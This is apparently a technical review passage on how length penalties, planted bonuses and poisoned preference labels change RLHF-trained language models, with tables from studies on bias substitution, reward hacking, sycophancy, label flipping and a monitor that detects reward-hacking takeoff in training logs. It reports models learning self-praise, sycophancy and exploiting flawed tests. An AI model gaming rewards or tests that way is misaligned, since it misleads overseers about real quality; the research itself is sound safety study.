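Lamparth and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on what else a length penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using a public 8-billion-parameter reward model and a β of 0.02. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

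| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the base policy's level. The runs differed only in the penalty, so this is good evidence that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the changes.

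Lamparth and colleagues say a correction causes "bias substitution" if another unwanted feature shifts in the trained policy and the true quality of the answers doesn't improve. If quality falls but no other unwanted feature shifts, they call it "overcorrection".

They describe optimization pressure as moving from length to confidence. One way this could happen follows from the linear-Gaussian formula, in which a penalty on length also shifts every feature correlated with length. If short answers contain fewer hedges, the penalty will raise confidence even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues likewise expect length penalties to discourage hedging.

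The other possible explanation is a limit on how far the policy can move. If a reward equally favors two independent, normally distributed features and training stops at a KL divergence of 2 nats, each feature can shift by 1.4 standard deviations. Removing one feature from the reward lets the other shift by 2 standard deviations at the same divergence. But this only enlarges an existing shift, and confidence hadn't shifted in the runs without a penalty, so the correlation between length and hedging seems the more likely explanation.

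Neither mechanism obviously explains the 15-point loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. Shorter responses may have left the model less room to work out the answer. The penalty may also have damaged the model in some other way, although the steady MMLU score makes broad damage less likely.

Not every correlated feature changed under the length penalty; in the GRPO runs, the rate at which the model flipped its answers showed no statistically significant change. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt, so a length penalty might be expected to make a model more sycophantic. But flipping an answer isn't the same as endorsing someone's conduct, so the two results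 don't necessarily conflict.

### Why tests on fixed data miss bias substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. This can show that the model no longer rewards length on that set, but the effect of training also depends on the answers the base policy generates.

Suppose two developers train with the same corrected reward, and the correction lowers average length by 1.25 standard deviations in both cases. Hedging is uncorrelated with length in the first developer's base policy, so it doesn't change, but in the second's the correlation is 0.5, so hedging falls by 0.625 standard deviations. Testing the reward model on fixed answers wouldn't reveal this difference, because both developers would get the same result.

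Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version. They hold the test data, reward model, correction, true quality and β constant and construct four base policies. Training leads to a clean success, a success with a side effect, bias substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the base policy. No score computed from the fixed data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The theorem does not show that such cases are common.

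They also prove that comparing the policies trained with and without the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided testers measure true quality and every other unwanted feature. In practice, they recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two base policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy.

The effect of a length penalty also depends on which answers are used to calculate the correlation. Suppose answers to essay questions average 400 tokens and 2 points, and answers to arithmetic questions average 100 tokens and 1 point, but length makes no difference to reward among answers to the same question. Length and reward are strongly correlated across all the answers, and subtracting 1 point per 300 tokens removes this correlation. But an essay now scores 0.33 points lower than an equally good answer to the same question that is 100 tokens shorter.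 Because training compares answers to the same prompt, this penalty would create a bias toward short answers where none existed.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they rechecked a published correction that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school math problems, all five models still favored longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before.

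The effects on best-of-n were mixed. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Lamparth and colleagues also rechecked a correction that finds a linear signal of the bias inside the reward model and removes it. The correction still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

Most published corrections lack the measurements needed to rule out bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works and found that in five of them, including the two they rechecked, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of a trained policy. None measured a trained policy's stated confidence.

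### Equal biases in the labels, unequal changes in behavior

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared length and formatting in one preference dataset, MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments from 227 identified annotators. Annotators preferred the longer answer about 73% of the time when it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They also preferred the answer with markdown about 73% of the time when only one answer used it.

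DPO turned these equal preferences into very different changes. It lengthened a small Qwen model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, but raised its markdown rate only from 58.3% to 61.8%, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers similarly grew by 68 tokens, while its markdown rate rose by less than a point.

Yet the models had learned the annotators' preference for markdown. DPO's implicit reward, which is calculated from the policy's probabilities, predicted the labels in new comparisons with about 7 percentage points higher accuracy when only one of the answers used markdown. The two findings are compatible because the accuracy gap reflects how the policy scores existing answers, while the markdown rate measures what it writes. Checking only the outputs would therefore have missed the bias, and the implicit reward alone would have led someone to expect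 more markdown than the models wrote.

Ferrara and colleagues' correction, BA-DPO, adds a bias term to the formula for each annotator's votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ · (g(A) − g(B)))

Here g is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and θ is the annotator's bias toward it. Training fits θ and the policy together. If θ accounts for the annotators' preference for long answers, the policy doesn't have to fit it. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length in both models and closed the accuracy gap for markdown in the smaller one. The remaining growth in length may reflect a real advantage of longer answers or an effect of DPO's loss function.

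The labels aren't enough to determine how much of the preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant c to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtracting c from every annotator's θ, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. But the choice of c affects the policy. Adding c multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature, relative to the same answer without it, by e^(c/β), just as a deliberate bonus of c points would.

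To test BA-DPO on a known bias, researchers added signatures to answers and simulated annotators who favored certain names. DPO raised the small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO brought it back to about 55%. Across both models and two kinds of name bias, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO, an earlier method that adds a length penalty to DPO. At its published strength, the small model's answers fell to 138 tokens, half the length of the base policy's, and its markdown rate rose to 70%, even after adjusting for length. They interpret this as bias substitution, but answers that short suggest a badly damaged model. At a quarter of that strength, R-DPO removed 77% of the added length, and the markdown rate was 63.4%, within the margin of error of ordinary DPO's. This data therefore provides clear evidence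 of substitution only under an extreme penalty.

### Editing the reward model's neurons

Another kind of correction changes the reward model after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scored an answer, they replaced each of these neurons' activity with its median over 500 examples. They edited 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 0.085% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Most of the neurons correlated with these features were in the early layers.

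The edited reward models labeled data for DPO, and the answers of Gemma-2-9B trained on that data were measured on a standard set of questions. Editing the smaller reward model reduced the growth in answer length only from 16% to 14%. With the larger one, answers grew 22% longer with or without the edit. The edits were gentle, and length-corrected win rates improved in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

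Corrections for length alone had larger effects. A simple length penalty on the smaller reward model made Gemma's answers 10% shorter than before DPO, but exclamation marks rose to 0.66 per answer, compared with 0.50 under the uncorrected reward model. The other length correction raised the figure to 0.62. With the larger reward model, neither correction increased exclamation marks, so these results are at most weak evidence of bias substitution.

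Answers can grow longer even when the preference labels are nearly balanced on length. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter reward model used for comparison chose the longer answer in only 50.75% of pairs, but DPO on its labels still made Gemma's answers 26% longer. The labels may still have favored length, because that percentage doesn't reflect how much longer the winning answers were. DPO's loss function may also have contributed.

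### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

These penalties were chosen by trial and error or taken from earlier work. Shapira and colleagues derive one for agreement with a user's false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, as measured by KL divergence, that agrees with the user no more often than the base policy does. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer produces it. With β as the KL coefficient, the penalty for a given prompt is

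λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the base policy's averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement, and the penalty is zero.

Suppose β is 0.04 and 20% of the base policy's answers agree with the user. Half of the agreeing answers score 0 and half score 0.2, while all the correcting answers score 0.1. The average reward gap is zero, but the ratio m₁/m₀ is 6.1 because the exponential gives more weight to high scores. Ordinary RLHF would raise agreement to about 60% at the optimum. Penalizing agreeing answers by 0.04 · log(6.1), or about 0.073 points, would keep agreement at 20%, whereas a penalty based on the average gap would be zero.

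The right penalty depends on how far training goes. If the run stopped early and resembled the optimum for a β of 0.22, a penalty of about 0.022 would be enough. The penalty of 0.073 would then cut agreement to about 17%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement at the base policy's level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. A policy could learn to exploit a detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing the user's view through selective framing.

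Shapira and colleagues call their analysis of the penalty theoretical. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. But nobody has yet shown in a full training run that the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty does.

### From penalties to bonuses

A penalty is a negative bonus, so these experiments also provide evidence about deliberate bonuses. If a length penalty can raise stated confidence, a bonus for recommending a product could also change traits that tend to accompany recommendations, such as an enthusiastic tone. Tests of the reward model on fixed data would be no better at predicting this. For example, if none of the test answers contained a recommendation, the bonus wouldn't change any scores.

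A bonus and a penalty of equal size shift a behavior's log-odds equally in opposite directions, but the resulting changes in percentage points can differ greatly. In the product example, the bonus of 0.1 raised the rate from 5% to 39%, while a penalty of 0.1 would lower it from 5% to 0.4%. For a behavior with a base rate of 95%, the penalty causes the larger change in percentage points.

A penalty on a common feature affects many answers from the first training step, whereas a bonus for a rare behavior has no effect until training samples that behavior. Most of the corrections concern length and formatting, which are already common, so these corrections are better evidence about bonuses for common behaviors than about bonuses for rare ones.

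Lamparth and colleagues' experiment also shows that a real training run can change a model much less than the formula predicts. Their strongest penalty was 0.08 points per token. At a β of 0.02, each extra token would divide an answer's relative probability by e⁴, or about 55, unless the rest of the reward compensated. GRPO's rescaling may have weakened the penalty, but even at a fifth of its strength, each extra token would more than halve the probability. The optimal policy would probably write extremely short answers, but the trained models' answers were only 17% shorter.

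## Bonuses and biases planted on purpose

Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of their length penalty, so they knew exactly how they had changed the reward. Other researchers have also deliberately rewarded particular behaviors, either by adding points directly to the reward or by altering preference labels so that a reward model learns the bias. Several also trained a comparison model without the planted reward, which most studies of accidental correlations don't do.

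### Half a point for one feature

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from a language model that judged each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric). A second judge looked for one chosen feature, and any answer with that feature (g = 1) earned a bonus:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 · g

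This bonus was large, since the rubric score ranges from 0 to 1. At the optimum for a β of 0.04, it would multiply the odds of the feature by about 270,000. A feature found in one answer in 10,000 would then appear in 96% of answers.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). They tested four features on each set: certain words or phrases, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing remark, and self-praise, such as a note at the end about how well the answer meets the request. The feature became much more common in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were warm remarks on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench.

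Wang and colleagues dated each takeoff to the first step at which the average bonus per answer reached about 0.1 points and the feature appeared in a substantial share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Prompts | Feature | Takeoff step (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
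| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Warm remark | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain phrase | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |

The odds ratio is calculated over the first 60 steps, before any feature became much more frequent. It is the odds of the feature among successful answers (those with a rubric score above 0.5) divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

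On both sets of prompts, the rapid increase began sooner for features with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning the task makes such features more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. Learning the task does not make a feature more common if that feature tends to accompany failure.

But the differences in success seem too small to explain the delays. Suppose half of the answers without self-praise succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of the answers with self-praise would succeed. Even if success earned a full point, self-praise would lower the average reward from success by only 0.15 points, leaving a net advantage of 0.35 after the bonus. The same calculation gives the rewarded words on VerInstruct an advantage of 0.52. That is 1.5 times as large, yet self-praise took four times as long to take off.

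Differences in base rate could account for the rest, because how common a feature is affects how fast it is learned but not its odds ratio. Under the simple policy gradient described earlier, a feature that starts out four times as rare takes about four times as long to become common. Wang and colleagues also suggest that two features never became common because they were rare at the start.

### Larger bonuses

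Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. The table shows the training step at which each feature reached a given share of answers.

| Bonus | HealthBench phrase, 20% | HealthBench phrase, 60% | VerInstruct format, 20% | VerInstruct format, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 139 | 168 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 111 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 100 | 169 | 312 |

More than tripling the bonus made the phrase appear about 60 steps earlier but made no difference to the format. GRPO's rescaling may partly explain this, because when a bonus accounts for most of the reward differences within a group of answers, rescaling largely cancels the effect of its size.

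The format was also harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words every time, the warm remark 99% of the time, and self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. This could explain why the format spread slowly even after it had begun to spread.

The repeated runs also weaken the case for the odds ratio. Wang and colleagues conclude that features with lower ratios took off later at every bonus size. But with bonuses of 0.3 and 1, the format had a higher ratio than the phrase (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and still took off much later. The same is true at a bonus of 0.5 if the ratios are calculated from the first 30 steps instead of 60. The two features belong to different sets of prompts, which may obscure the relationship, but six runs are too few to establish it.

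### What the planted bonus cost

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each set of prompts without a bonus. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct without a bonus raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the original model's score of 42.8 rose to 47.4 after training without a bonus and fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The other bonuses that models learned to earn also left them 3 to 6 points below the models trained without a bonus.

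A model could in principle earn the bonus without writing worse answers, by giving its best answer and then praising it. The losses therefore suggest that a large bonus can crowd out learning the task.

Some general tests showed little or no damage. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard has similar biases.

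Another experiment tested whether software could find when the planted feature took off, using training logs that contained the prompts, answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. An AI agent that compared answers from different stages of training placed the six takeoffs an average of 20 steps from the reference dates. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained a takeoff, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

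### Changing the base rate first

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of base rate more directly. The experiment rewarded models for producing the exact movie quote comparing life to a box of chocolates. An answer earned 1 point if it contained the quote and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling.

Before this training, the researchers made two altered versions of each model. They trained one on examples that included the quote, which raised the quote's base rate. They trained the other to avoid the quote, after which it never appeared in 10,000 samples.

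| Model | Version | Quote rate before | Quote rate after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Raised | 28.75% | 99.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Unaltered | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Raised | 14.04% | 98.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unaltered | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Raised | 7.96% | 92.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unaltered | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Raised | 42.8% | 100% | not calculable |
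| Qwen3-8B | Unaltered | 0.00% | 0.00% | none observed |

None of the versions trained to avoid the quote learned to use it. The unaltered version of Qwen3-8B, the largest model, didn't either, so size didn't make up for the missing behavior.

At the optimum, a given reward and β would change the log-odds by the same amount in every version. In the two smallest models, however, the log-odds changed much more in the version with the higher base rate, as one would expect if the runs ended before the rarer behavior had time to grow. Qwen2-7B is an exception, but both of its versions were close to 100%, where small differences have a large effect on log-odds. The unaltered version also plateaued for about 40 steps before it improved.

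No single base rate guarantees that a behavior will spread. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one competition mathematics problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unaltered model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% afterward, while a version that started at 26.6% reached 85.9%. In the earlier experiment, the quote had risen to 99.9% from a base rate similar to the unaltered model's. Solving the problem takes a long chain of steps, and the two experiments used different models, so the difference between their results may not come from the reward.

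When the reward also gave partial credit for reaching each of several intermediate steps, the unaltered model's success rate on the mathematics problem rose to 92.2%. Rewarding text for its resemblance to the quote brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Even if a model almost never produces the complete behavior, it may produce parts of it often enough to earn a reward. The relevant base rate is therefore how often the model does anything that earns points, even if it falls short of the complete behavior.

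The version trained to avoid the correct answer to the mathematics problem never solved it, even with partial credit. But its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it was relearning some of the steps.

In these experiments, the planted reward was almost the whole reward, so little else could obscure it.

### Openly chosen rewards

Developers can also publish the behaviors they reward and the weight they give each one. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the written principles for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

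Three models ranked answers according to the principles, and each model's initial weights were the ones that best predicted its rankings. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and close to zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B, even though the principles discourage sycophancy. Gemma's reward thus contained an incidental correlation of the kind found in RLHF reward models, but this one was visible in the weights.

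Gaebler and colleagues then added a penalty for sycophancy. They asked the trained models to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments. It never quite disappeared, partly because the scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

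In a political test of the same method, raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by an equal amount moved all three models toward conservative positions, including on topics left out of training. The deliberate reward therefore spilled over, as OpenAI believes its accidental reward for goblins did.

The political weights had little effect on how harmful the answers were, but a larger reward for helpfulness made the answers both more helpful and more harmful, and made some models' answers more liberal. An openly chosen weight can therefore affect traits other than the one it is named for.

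In these experiments, the researchers took the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on it, instead of using reinforcement learning. The reward can affect training only by changing which answer ranks highest, so once the least sycophantic answer always wins, a larger penalty has no further effect. Reinforcement learning against the same reward could go further because the model keeps generating new answers.

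### Biases planted in preference labels

Adding points directly to the reward requires access to the reward calculation. Someone who supplies preference labels can also influence the reward, but only through what the reward model learns from those labels.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *RLHFPoison*. They started with comparisons in which raters had picked the less harmful answer, reversed 5% of the labels to favor the longer answer, and trained a reward model on the result. They then used the reward model to train LLaMA-7B with PPO. In one version they reversed randomly chosen pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and in another they chose pairs expected to have a larger effect.

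| Labels | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Average answer length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.5% | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed at random | 46.1% | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed by choice | 50.2% | 85.6 | 9.9% |

Reversing 5% of the labels so that the longer answer wins raises its share of wins by 5 percentage points. When the labels to reverse were picked at random, the reward model's preference for longer answers on test pairs rose by 4.5 points, nearly matching the planted bias. When they were chosen deliberately, the preference rose by nearly 9 points.

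The average length rose by 10 tokens with random reversals and by 22 with chosen ones, so the growth was roughly proportional to the shift in the reward model's preference. But even the most biased reward model, at 50.2%, had no overall preference for longer answers. The unchanged labels had favored shorter answers, and the reversals mostly cancelled that preference.

The control is a model trained with the original labels, so the added length measures the effect of the reversals rather than of RLHF as a whole. Some of the reversed labels also favored the more harmful of two answers, which probably explains why harmful answers became more common. A direct bonus for length wouldn't have contained this signal.

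In another experiment, the researchers reversed 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. If these figures are shares of answers, the log-odds rose by 5.2. With a β of 0.04, the optimal policy would show the same increase if answers with exclamation marks scored only 0.21 points higher than those without. Exclamation marks were probably rare in the original comparisons too, so few labels would have contradicted the planted ones, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with planted formatting bias.

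A bias planted for one kind of prompt also affected others. When the researchers reversed pairs only among questions that began with "How", answers to those questions were 15.6 tokens longer than the control model's. Answers to other prompts, whose labels were unchanged, were 8.8 tokens longer, more than half the increase for "How" questions.

Removing the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fit worst reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Answers still averaged 76.8 tokens, almost 14 more than with unchanged labels.

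### Labels that a reward model cannot fully learn

The form of the reward model can limit how much of a planted bias reaches the policy. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by having a model recommend either an occupation held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. They varied only the person's name and pronouns.

The researchers planted the bias by reversing, with probability q, each label that went against gender stereotypes. If half of the labels originally matched the stereotype, a q of 0.2 would raise that share to 60%, and a q of 1 to 100%. They trained both ordinary reward models and ones based on their written criteria, then used each to select answers for fine-tuning.

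With ordinary reward models, the trained policies made more stereotyped recommendations as q increased. They also began to recommend movies by gender, although the planted bias concerned only jobs. With the reward models based on written criteria, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little. The result was similar for all three trained models.

One written criterion covered treating people differently by gender, but not which gender benefited. The reward model could therefore reward or penalize different treatment in general, but it couldn't directly reward recommending particular jobs to women and others to men. It could still learn to do so through other criteria that happened to accompany stereotyped recommendations, but this apparently had little effect.

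This protection depends on what the criteria leave out. If a criterion had recorded whether an answer matched a stereotype, the reward model could have learned the bias directly from the labels. The criteria could express sycophancy, for example, and Gaebler and colleagues found that Gemma's reward gave this unwanted preference a positive weight.

### A planted bias that barely changed the policy

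*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026), by researchers at Google, provides the main counterexample to the idea that training magnifies reward biases. It describes a method for detecting whether an AI company has trained on users' private documents. The method is to plant an unusual association in a document and later check whether the model has picked it up.

Researchers placed a marker in some documents and added an instruction to the user's question. If the document contained the marker, the model was supposed to insert a particular string, such as eleven random capital letters, into its answer. Simulated user feedback favored answers with the string when the marker was present. Only 1% of the training examples were set up this way.

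The experiment used two tasks, answering questions about documents (RepliQA) and summarizing meetings (QMSum). For each task, the researchers trained 50 models with the documents included and 50 without them.

| Measure | RepliQA | QMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's bias, in reward points | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Policy's shift, in nats of log-probability | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Second number divided by the first | 17% | 23% |

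The reward model's bias is how much higher it scored an answer with the string when the document contained the marker. The policy's shift is how much the marker raised the log-probability of the string. Chen and colleagues call the last row a transmission ratio. They conclude that reinforcement learning weakens reward biases instead of amplifying them, which they call "lossy transmission".

However, the two numbers have different units, so their ratio isn't the share of the bias that survived training. For example, multiplying the rewards and the KL coefficient by 10 would leave the optimal policy unchanged but lower the ratio on RepliQA from 17% to 1.7%.

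To compare the two numbers, one first has to divide the reward bias by β. The researchers used a β of 0.04 with GRPO and 0.01 with PPO. If the marker didn't change the scores of ordinary answers, a bias of 0.48 points would produce a shift of about 12 nats at the optimum for the larger β and 48 nats for the smaller one. The observed shift of 0.08 is less than 1% of either figure. Training therefore fell much further short of the optimum than the reported ratio suggests. (GRPO's rescaling changes the exact prediction, but it would have to weaken the reward more than a hundredfold to account for the difference.)

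A shift of 0.08 nats raises the string's probability by about 8%. A one-in-a-million chance would become 1.08 in a million. No reader of the model's answers would notice this, and the researchers could detect it only by averaging the model's internal probabilities over many examples. Even then, their test identified only 67% of the models trained on RepliQA documents when they allowed it to wrongly flag 10% of the others.

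The loss doesn't appear to have occurred in the reward model. On an unmarked document, the simulated users approved of an answer 60% or 40% of the time, depending on a rough measure of quality. On a marked document, the approval rate was 10 percentage points higher if the answer included the string and 10 points lower if it didn't. A reward model that fit these rates perfectly would score an answer with the string about 0.4 points higher on a marked document than on an unmarked one. The measured biases of 0.48 and 0.53 are close to that.

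Chen and colleagues attribute the weak effect on the policy to the KL penalty, but their comparison of PPO and GRPO gives little support for this. If the penalty had limited the shift, PPO's smaller β should have produced a shift about four times as large as GRPO's. Instead, GRPO's average shift was slightly larger, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Differences between the training and the test could explain more. During training, the question included an instruction to insert the string when the marker was present. In the test, the question appears to have had no such instruction and to have been the same with and without the marker. A model could have earned the reward by getting better at following the instruction, without learning to connect the marker to the string. The test would then have measured whether the training carried over to questions without the instruction,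 rather than the behavior that earned the reward.

The instruction also raised the string's base rate. A model almost never writes a particular string of random letters unprompted, and Chen and colleagues say they strengthened the instruction so that the string would appear early in training. Without the instruction, the string would probably have been too rare for any answer containing it to be rewarded.

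The marker also appeared in only 1% of prompts, during a single pass through the training data. The shift weakened when the researchers reduced this share to 0.5%, and was close to zero at 0.1%. By comparison, Wang, Hao and colleagues offered their bonus on every prompt for hundreds of steps.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can have a clear bias that hardly affects the policy in a particular test. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally passes on about a fifth of a reward bias. Measuring how much the rewarded behavior itself changed would require repeating the test with the instruction included and counting how often each model inserts the string.

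## How well accidental correlations predict deliberate bonuses

The argument that accidental correlations predict the effect of deliberate bonuses rests on two claims. The first is that the optimizer responds to a reward regardless of why it is given. The second is that training magnifies small, consistent rewards, as shown by accidents such as length bias. If both are true, training should also magnify a small deliberate bonus.

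### The optimizer has no access to intent

Two rewards that give every answer the same score have the same effect on training, whether they are deliberate or accidental. This is close to certain, but an accidental reward and a deliberate one will almost never match on every answer, even when their average reward gaps are equal.

In the earlier product example, a constant bonus of 0.1 points at a β of 0.04 raised recommendations from 5% to 39% at the optimum. Suppose instead that the extra reward averages 0.1 but varies from one recommendation to the next, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 and unrelated to the rest of the reward. The odds then rise by a factor of

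exp(0.1/β + 0.05²/(2β²))

This is about 27 instead of 12.2, and the rate reaches 58%, because the optimal policy favors the recommendations that earn the most reward. An inconsistent accidental reward can therefore have a larger effect than a constant bonus with the same average. Under weak optimization, the two have nearly the same effect because only the average gap matters.

Intent also matters indirectly. Someone planting a bonus can choose a behavior that no evaluation measures, and can decide which prompts earn it.

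### How small the accidental rewards were

WebGPT's labels favored longer answers only slightly, but a reward model based only on which answer was longer would still score the longer one 0.23 points higher. At a β of 0.04, this gap multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. This suggests that a weak pattern in the labels can become a strong reward, which is different from a weak reward producing a strong behavior.

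A deliberate bonus is added directly to the reward instead of being learned from labels, so its size relative to β matters most. The WebGPT result is of little use for predicting the effect of a 0.01 bonus, which raises the odds of the rewarded feature by only 28% at the optimum. The result is more relevant to a 0.1 bonus, which is large compared with β but would look small next to the 0.82 points of reward that PPO gained on WebGPT.

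Most of the accidental cases also lack a control run. Experiments that changed only the preference labels, such as one in which Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed 5% of them, give better evidence of cause.

### Cases that nobody reports

Researchers have more reason to publish a bias that grew than one that did not. Suppose half of all accidental reward gaps cause a visible change in behavior, and researchers publish 80% of those cases but only 10% of the others. Then 89% of the published cases will show a visible change.

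An experiment that reports every feature it tests avoids part of this problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bonus in eight settings, and the rewarded feature became common in six. With so few settings, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 35% to 97%. Their bonus of 0.5 points was also very large.

Other failures are easy to overlook. DPO barely increased markdown in Ferrara and colleagues' models, although annotators clearly preferred it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built coding problems with flawed tests that a model could exploit. Qwen models learned to exploit the tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. A LessWrong post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, describes seven models that never started cheating at a word game, although its author expected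 them to. The study was exploratory and used one small model with a single random seed.

However, people also fail to report growth that they don't notice. OpenAI, for example, counted how often ChatGPT said "goblin" only because a researcher had asked about the word. A behavior that nobody measures could grow much more without appearing in the literature. The chance that a given bonus works is probably lower than the published accidents suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how much lower.

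### Rare behaviors that don't improve the answer

Length and lists are common in ordinary answers and often accompany better content. A planted behavior may have neither advantage.

An accidental length bias can look more powerful than it was because length is correlated with quality. Suppose longer answers score 0.30 points higher among the base policy's own answers, but only 0.05 points higher when the content is the same. The change in behavior depends on the full 0.30. Someone who attributed it to the 0.05 would expect a deliberate bonus of 0.05 to shift the log-odds about six times as much as it really would. Forecasts based on accidental correlations should therefore use the gap among the base policy's own answers, not the gap between answers with the same content.

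Rarity is a weaker objection, at least for long runs. Bold text appeared in only 0.37% of the answers from Zhang and colleagues' starting model, and it still became common. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave models instruction-following tasks with hidden rewards for certain keywords. A keyword's initial frequency could predict whether models would learn to use it, but no frequency was low enough to be safe, since training amplified even patterns with a base rate near zero.

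Almost never producing a behavior is still different from never producing it. Clay and colleagues' models never learned the movie quote after training had removed it from their outputs.

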